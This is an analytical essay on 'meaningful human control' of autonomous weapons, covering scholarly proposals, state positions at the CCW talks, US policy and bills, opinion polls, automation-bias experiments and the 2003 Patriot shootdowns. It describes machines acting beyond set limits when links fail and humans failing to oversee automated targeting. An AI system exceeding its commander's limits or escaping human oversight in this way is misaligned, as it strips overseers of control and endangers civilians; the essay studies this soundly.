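The Modern War Institute article *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants. In the example, the public asks only whether the operator had control. The article extends the question to the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who allowed the weapon to be used in that environment.

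Ekelhof is right that armies spread control over many people, and her view helps guard against blaming whoever acted last. But describing where control lies doesn't establish how much of it is enough, and when control is spread, each person can assume that somebody else did the checking. The Dutch government has defended a version of this view, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call the "wider loop". They think it can work for a target that staff have already found and mapped, such as a bridge. It works badly for targets that turn up after launch, especially among civilians, because the planners can no longer affect what happens. The ammunition truck falls between these cases. Even if the staff had planned the attack perfectly at two o'clock, the enemy would still have emptied the truck at 2:40.

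### Meaningful human command

Another rival proposal replaces "control" with "command". Writing from Australia, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that control assumes a human who keeps watching a machine and can always step in. Such supervision, they say, needs a radio link, which an enemy will jam, and gives up the speed that made the machine worth having. Armies that practise mission command already let human subordinates choose their own methods. Meaningful human command would likewise let machines act on their own within the commander's intent.

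The Australian philosopher Kate Devitt had used the term in 2023 for something different. She based her idea on the instructions patients leave for their doctors in case they later cannot speak. A commander would write similar instructions for a weapon, saying what it may do in a range of circumstances. However, a doctor is present to interpret the patient's wishes, while nobody can interpret the commander's instructions for an aircraft without a radio link.

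Hepworth and colleagues explain their own proposal with a fictional rescue. A soldier lies unconscious during a battle, and sending a helicopter is too dangerous. The commander puts the soldier on an uncrewed ground vehicle, chooses one of the three routes it offers, and tells it to send him a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander finds out partway through and approves.

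A good driver would probably have done the same. But the example is a rescue, where late approval does little harm. If an armed drone exceeded its limits when the radio failed, the commander's approval would come after people were dead. The limit also failed when the commander could not enforce it. A weapon that could only break off or ask again would have stayed within it.

The proposal also criticizes a rather narrow idea of control. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, so their standard does not require constant supervision. Unlike the machine, a human subordinate under mission command can still refuse a criminal order. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander and a machine cannot trust each other as two soldiers can.

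### What control is supposed to achieve

The philosopher Linda Eggert raises a more basic doubt in her 2024 chapter *Rethinking "Meaningful Human Control"*. She questions whether human control serves the moral purposes people expect it to. Amoroso and Tamburrini list those purposes as stopping a malfunction from killing civilians, making sure that somebody is accountable, and leaving decisions about life and death to a moral agent.

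Human control may not prevent mistakes, because people make them too, as the anxious police officers in Heller's example did despite having full control of their guns. The importance of having a moral agent decide depends largely on the value of that agent's freedom to spare a lawful target.

Miller (2025), an Australian philosopher, points out that "meaningful" can have two senses. It can mean that control is effective, so that the weapon does what its user wants, or that the user is morally responsible and uses that control rightly. A commander who wants the children beside the truck dead can have control in the first sense but not the second. With a clear picture, a reliable radio and a weapon that responds at once, he has fully effective control, which lets him kill them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing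 bad goals.

Meaningful human control in the effective sense therefore gives an army weapons that stop on command, but not the benefits of having soldiers who refuse criminal orders.

### The responsibility gap

Supporters of human control cite accountability more often than any other reason for it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what they will do and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could act unexpectedly, its commander never ordered the attack, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense.

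Accidents happen in war with any weapon, so a death for which nobody is guilty is not always a gap in responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini limit the gap to attacks that would make a human attacker criminally responsible but for which nobody is guilty when a machine carries them out. If a patrol watched villagers load sacks of grain onto the truck and fired at them anyway, a court could convict the soldiers. When the aircraft dives at the same truck, the commander honestly believes it is full of ammunition, so nobody has knowingly decided to attack civilians, as the soldiers would have.

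Existing law covers this poorly. Commanders can be liable for crimes by subordinates under their effective control, but a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which careless commanders may lack. Roff and Moyes would treat the weapon as a tool and hold the people who use it to account. Roff has also compared advanced weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers could be guilty of dereliction of duty if they failed to train or look after the animals. Under that approach, a court could convict someone, but of a much less serious offence than killing civilians.

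Some writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Hepworth and colleagues say that a weapon's use always follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Miller argues that commanders and politicians are morally responsible for the harm if they deploy a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. In his view, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. He treats a gap in the law as a separate matter.

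They are right that somebody always decides to use the weapon, but that does not settle what that person is responsible for. The drunk driver is to blame for the crash because he had already done wrong by drinking before driving. A commander who sends a badly tested weapon over a village is in much the same position. But if a commander had good reason to trust the weapon and checked the area carefully, the deaths cannot be traced back to an earlier fault. Miller's argument therefore closes the responsibility gap only where the deployment was reckless or negligent, though those may be most of the cases that matter. Sharing the blame among several people can also leave each of them with too little to prosecute.

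Real control would close much of the remaining gap in responsibility. If a supervisor saw the sacks of grain, had a working radio and thirty seconds to use it, and let the aircraft dive, he would be about as guilty as a patrol leader who let his men fire. *An absurdist ethics of AI* summarises a later proposal by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci to extend this control beyond the supervisor. They would structure the whole organisation, from the developer to the government that uses the system, so that outsiders can see what each person intended and was able to do.

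Control in name only would be worse than leaving the gap open, because it could shift blame onto someone with little power to prevent the mistake. The American anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The officer with 20 seconds for each target could become one. Investigators could blame him because he approved the target, but if the army sent him hundreds of targets and no means of checking them, he had little chance of catching the mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked real control is unfair and may also fail in court. To find the right person, investigators would have to ask who decided that 20 seconds was enough.

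A state is responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty, so it may owe compensation to the villager for his truck, and to the families of anyone killed while loading it, before that question is answered. Roff and Moyes mention strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, as one way to extend the responsibility of commanders and operators. Strict liability is a poor basis for sending someone to prison, though it may be a fair basis for making them pay compensation.

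## What states, armed forces and campaigners demand

Scholars can leave governments to define "meaningful", but a government drafting a treaty or military directive has to choose its wording, which affects the weapons it may keep. Campaigners want to ban some autonomous weapons, while several of the strongest military powers want no new binding rules. Some proposals would prohibit the aircraft that hunts for the ammunition truck, and others would allow it.

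### Bans on some weapons and limits on the rest

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Its main reason is accountability. In a March statement to the CCW's expert group, it argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only "if there is meaningful human control over weapons systems" (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It also said that a key component of that control is the user's understanding of how a system works. A commander who could stop a weapon but did not know what would trigger it would therefore lack meaningful control.

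The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks for something similar. In its August working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. After the November conference, it repeated that states should also prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. "Unpredictable" overlaps with the campaign's "cannot be meaningfully controlled", but a weapon could fit one description and not the other. A munition that searches for and attacks warships in a closed-off stretch of sea and shuts down after an hour may be quite predictable even though nobody can call it back.

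The ammunition truck shows why the Red Cross wants more than a ban on targeting people. That ban would not forbid the attack, even with children standing beside the truck, because the aircraft is searching for a vehicle. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would forbid it, because only the truck's present use makes it a military objective. A ban on targeting people would also not have covered the drone in Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators believe, its software was searching for a propane tank. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilian petrol stations, but a rule about the weapon would apply before anyone launched it.

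António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". He wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The UN human rights office fears that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will get hold of them. A treaty could not stop a gang from fitting a cheap computer to a hobby drone, though it could discourage companies from selling such weapons ready-made.

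### States that want a treaty

At least a hundred states have called for binding rules, but the number depends on what they are asked to support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly decides by vote, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block negotiations there despite wide support for the resolution.

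Several governments gave their reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria said that humans "must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems". It fears "a myriad of national approaches" if each government interprets existing law for itself. One army might then decide that the law requires a working radio link, while its opponent decides that choosing the search area is enough.

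Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding rules and political promises. South Africa wants negotiations too, but only within the CCW. Panama complained that the expert group's report lacked guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. Panama also saw little point in repeating ten years of discussion, and proposed no more than five days of meetings if the new mandate resembled the old one. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards whatever mandate everyone could accept.

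Of these states, only France has large armed forces and a major arms industry, and it was also the most willing to compromise. Austria and Panama would give up little under a treaty. This helps explain why they have had difficulty persuading states that expect to fight with these weapons, though it does not make their arguments wrong.

### States that prefer existing law

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, because the law of war already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but thinks states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, which would let a state count almost any arrangement as human control.

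The claim about reducing harm could be true of some weapons. A munition that dives only on an active radar may kill fewer bystanders than a barrage fired at the same hillside. But the Russian delegate gave no example, and the Zaporizhzhia drone had killed three civilians two months earlier.

The United States also argues that existing law is enough. In September it avoided the question of legal force and focused on how the group should work. It asked for several more years, more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges about each state's practice. This more detailed work may lead to better rules, but it also delays them. Israel has argued in earlier rounds of the talks that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with it.

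Türkiye explained its conditions more precisely than anyone else. Before the expert group adopted its report, the Turkish delegate said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon, according to the United Nations transcript. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the detailed duties of precaution, and it reads each "must" in the report as going no further than its existing obligations. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, also asked that nobody interpret the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

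India objected to stigmatising new technology and said that countries "inhabit different security realities". It wanted the group to keep deliberating and to let states compare how they apply the agreed principles at home.

China's September statement supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the CCW, without specifying whether the rules should be binding. A Chinese working paper from 2022 had called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but defined them very narrowly, as weapons that operate without human control throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and teach themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China could support banning it and still build most of the autonomous weapons it might find useful.

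The United Kingdom called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject and asked for a mandate that could win broad support. It did not mention a treaty or negotiations, and it had resisted new binding rules in earlier rounds. Its 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. "Involvement" is looser than "control", since an engineer who writes a target profile is involved in every attack that uses it.

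States that oppose a treaty could also argue, though few did in September, that compliance would be very hard to check, because the same drone can attack with or without human approval depending on its software. States that obeyed the treaty might then face an enemy that had secretly kept the faster weapon. CCW states adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But armies gave up little by renouncing those lasers, whereas many now regard autonomy as their answer to jamming.

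### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 American government paper explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon, so a gun defending a ship in open water may need less human involvement than a drone over a town.

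"Judgment" and "control" differ mainly in when a person has to exercise them. The 2018 paper describes judgment as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This does not require manual control after launch. The commander who sent the aircraft exercised judgment when he planned the attack at two o'clock. By 2:40 the enemy had emptied the truck, and he needed control, meaning a radio link and someone to use it.

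Requiring human judgement is in one respect more demanding than requiring human control. A man who presses a button whenever a light comes on can stop the shooting, so he has a crude kind of control, which might be enough to meet a rule that required only control. But he makes no judgement about what he is shooting at.

The directive also requires testers to establish that a weapon can complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further instructions. Designers must make it possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve development, and a similar group must approve the weapon again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, though a law for fiscal 2026 requires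 the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

These constraints are real, but none prohibits a class of weapon. The same department writes the rules, applies them and decides on exceptions.

### New doctrine and a new command

American policy is moving towards less direct human involvement. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, includes a plan for AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. The doctrine gives speed as the reason and says that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so public knowledge of it depends on what Bloomberg's reporters saw.

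The same doctrine tells officers to prepare for machines that act first, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not provide any.

In the Pentagon's response to Bloomberg, an official went beyond the assurance about a human in the loop and said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This could be true of present AI and still be consistent with doctrine about future systems. The statement does not cover weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which uses ordinary radar and software rather than AI.

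In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the public statement of American policy. An update could tighten the rules on testing or remove a layer of approval. The memorandum's general emphasis on speed makes removing a layer of approval more likely.

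On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes his complaint that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He wants large numbers of cheap drones to replace some expensive aircraft and ships.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to make it ready for initial operations. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gave the Pentagon until 7 January to send Trump its choice of commander. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing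 law if he notifies Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation. In case Congress refuses, the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

The command's mission covers unmanned systems in general, many of which have remote human pilots, so its name overstates its focus on autonomous weapons in the strict sense. Still, the memo describes that mission in terms of speed, scale and cost. The army has also started to reorganise, with orders to speed up "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) for use by fiscal 2028. Officials under pressure to deliver large numbers of weapons quickly have a reason to treat testing and review as delays.

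### Bills in Congress

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what a system would need:

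- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor it
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic it used to select targets

"Ultimate human responsibility" would be weak by itself, because it could mean only naming an officer to blame afterwards. The list makes it more specific. The first three items, depending on how lawyers read them, could be hard to reconcile with a weapon that keeps attacking after its radio link fails. The records would help investigators find out whether a mistake began with the software, the target description or the person who approved it.

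The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the same draft accepts autonomous weapons in the armed forces and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The office that would have to check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

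Most of this language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also includes much of a bill by Representative Suhas Subramanyam and Senator Mark Kelly, whom Hegseth tried to punish over the video on unlawful orders. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced separate proposals. Gillibrand's would also have banned using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left that out.

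O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) point out in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision could override parts of the president's memorandum if it became law. A later president can rewrite a directive alone but would need Congress to change a statute. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it, even though it contained his amendment, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. In October there was still no final bill, and only the Senate version proposed a robotic and autonomous systems command, similar to Hegseth's.

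### The treaty talks

States began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in informal meetings in 2014. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the law of war applies in full and that humans must keep responsibility, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles prohibited nothing. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session that ran until three in the morning, at which both countries objected to any mention of human control.

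In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a new task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (UN, 2025). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it repeatedly over thirty days of formal meetings.

The wording on control changed a good deal. The draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operated without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. States then disagreed about when a person had to exercise this control and judgement. The chair asked whether a person could do so indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*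 (2025) reports that delegates were still arguing about what the phrase meant in September 2025. At the same session, 42 states declared themselves ready to move on to negotiations.

That winter the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will lists this among many small edits, but it mattered because the new placement implied that human control was an obligation in its own right, which Türkiye denied in September 2026.

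Much of the rest of the draft repeated existing law. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is illegal with any weapon. It went a little further by barring states from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, though states could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

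The report of September 2026 requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, according to the wording used by the chair and the American and Turkish delegates. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise them "directly or indirectly". If people can exercise them indirectly, the commander's preparations at two o'clock may be enough. The new word order could also matter, since "human" now describes only the judgement, and a state might argue that software can provide the control. Other delegates still spoke of human control, so this reading is far from certain. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France regretted that there were no limits on systems that alter their own mission parameters.

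Applied to the aircraft and the truck, the main formulas give these results. Governments might dispute some of them.

| Position | Wording | Is the aircraft allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | "meaningful human control" | Not if its users cannot control it meaningfully |
| Red Cross | "military objectives by nature" | No, because the truck is military only by use |
| Expert group, 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Depends on whether indirect control is enough |
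| United Kingdom | "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" | Possibly, since people planned the attack |
| United States | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, if it passes review and the commander takes proper care |
| Russia | "human control", in forms that states choose | The state using it decides |

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). A majority supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's president, Julien Thöni, some delegations would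 not accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November, the parties agreed on "develop" instead.

The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", as A News reported. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also emphasises how little the parties agreed. The mandate does go further than the last one, since the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one, but any party can still block the result in 2028.

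States that lose patience could negotiate a treaty outside the current talks, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, India, South Africa and South Korea warned against splitting the talks in this way. A separate treaty could be agreed faster and might make the banned weapons harder to buy, but it would not bind the powers that stayed out. Its members might also leave under threat, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the mine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

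### Public opinion

Campaigners often say the public wants a treaty, but the best recent evidence only partly supports this claim. In January 2026, Ipsos polled 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate respondents found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

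People in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones, and the fully automatic defence system came last everywhere. Even so, its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which does not fit a scale from 1 to 7.) Respondents therefore distinguished between killing with and without human oversight, much as campaigners do, but many were willing to accept both.

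Support for military AI depended most on what people thought of AI in general. Each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support for its military uses, while each extra point of approval for military force went with 0.17 points more. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference across the six uses together, though it went with less support for the automatic defence system. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may fear that rivals will build military AI anyway, but a single survey is not enough to test that explanation.

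Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, who might answer very differently. They asked about a defensive system, and they expect stronger moral opposition to an autonomous weapon used for attack. The aircraft searching the valley is closer to that kind of weapon. They also did not ask about a treaty, and someone who dislikes the automatic defence system may still not want their own country to give it up while a rival keeps one.

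## Evidence on whether human control can be preserved

The American directive, the treaty drafts and the bill in Congress all rely on a person who can tell bad proposals from good ones and will reject the bad ones. That person may instead accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement, which is called algorithm aversion. Critics of military AI mostly worry about automation bias, but until recently researchers had hardly tested soldiers for either.

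### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports what are probably the most realistic experiments so far. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system used for targeting, then ran two experiments on the replica with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property (summary reprinted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) by a researcher on what appears to be the same project.

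This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust software blindly, but it compares responses to two sources and does not measure how well anybody checked either. In an invented example, participants who approved 80 per cent of strikes on the software's information and 90 per cent on the officers' would count as averse to the software even if they had checked almost nothing. An experiment also cannot reproduce weeks of approving real strikes under superiors who want more targets. Adding features that explained the software's output reduced the aversion. An army would welcome that, but accepting recommendations more readily is an improvement only when they are right.

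*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers follow wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most trials they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, also 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

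On the easier pictures, where looking carefully was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they had read that its testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to them.

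In this experiment, the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, so the description of testing was useless. Paying attention to testing is still sensible, but a bad test report will mislead officers who trust it. One example is a report of 98 per cent accuracy from a range where half the objects are targets.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The figure is doubtful because they seem to have included trials in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer, although they say they counted only those in which it disagreed. The 236 cadets identified five easy pictures each, making 1,180 identifications. About 44 per cent of these, or 519, came with advice from the algorithm, which is close to the 516 trials the researchers counted.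 A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the algorithm confirm it and kept his answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make the rates at which wrong advice misled people too low, since an algorithm can't mislead somebody who has already made the same mistake. The cadets would probably still do better than the public if this were corrected.

It is less clear that military training is the reason. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets may have been more motivated or already more careful.

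Professional training does not always stop people from following wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a current language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

### When people give way to a machine

The aircraft task comes from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Sweden. Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz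 and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answers on an algorithm's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. About half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer did not necessarily mean being misled. The effects are also small. The main statistical models explain no more than about 2 per cent of the variation in who switched, so an army could not use these results to identify officers who would defer too readily.

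*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more alarming result. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with the symbol of an enemy or a civilian ally. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children.

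When the robot disagreed, the 135 laboratory participants changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and the 423 online participants did so 67 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 per cent before the robot spoke to 54 per cent in the trials where it disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they did not test soldiers. The participants also had some reason to defer to the robot, because they were unsure of their memory and, in the online experiment, rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

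Holbrook's participants may have changed their minds much more often than the cadets because they had less evidence to check. They could look at the returned picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was gone, so more time gave them nothing new to check. The cadets had only seconds, but on the easy pictures they could compare the aircraft with a guide. The samples and tasks differ in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's access to evidence matters more than how much time he has. An officer who receives only a name and a score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

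Advice can also change moral judgements about whom to spare. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which they could sacrifice all the soldiers, with six million deaths, sacrifice all the civilians, with four million deaths, or choose a compromise in between. The adviser first recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49 per cent of those with a robot and 48 per cent of those with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

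Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet about the same share changed their minds after advice from the robot as after advice from the human. Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they were asked to reconsider.

Supervisors also get tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, which would be dangerous in anyone who can authorise an attack.

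### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq. The British defence ministry's inquiry reconstructed the sequence:

1. The Tornado's transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to identify the aircraft as friendly, was not working. The crew probably did not know.
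2. The Patriot's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as flying straight at the battery.
3. The battery sent the coded signal and got no answer.
4. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through another battery and did not have the wider picture of friendly aircraft.
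5. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and killed both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

A human was in the loop, since the crew chose to launch, but almost all their information came from the system that had misclassified the Tornado. The inquiry blamed, among other things, the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were too broad, the missing communications, the transponder, and training that had taught crews to react quickly and trust the Patriot. It found that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it.

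On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the army had kept launchers on standby to prevent another accident. The Patriot's radar network then showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered crews to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. One battery was still set to fire automatically, so it fired once its launchers were ready. The army had added a human step, but the people performing it did not know that it would fire the missiles.

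The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, mistaken engagements will mostly hit friendly aircraft, even if such mistakes are rare. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe the accidents as a chain of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings.

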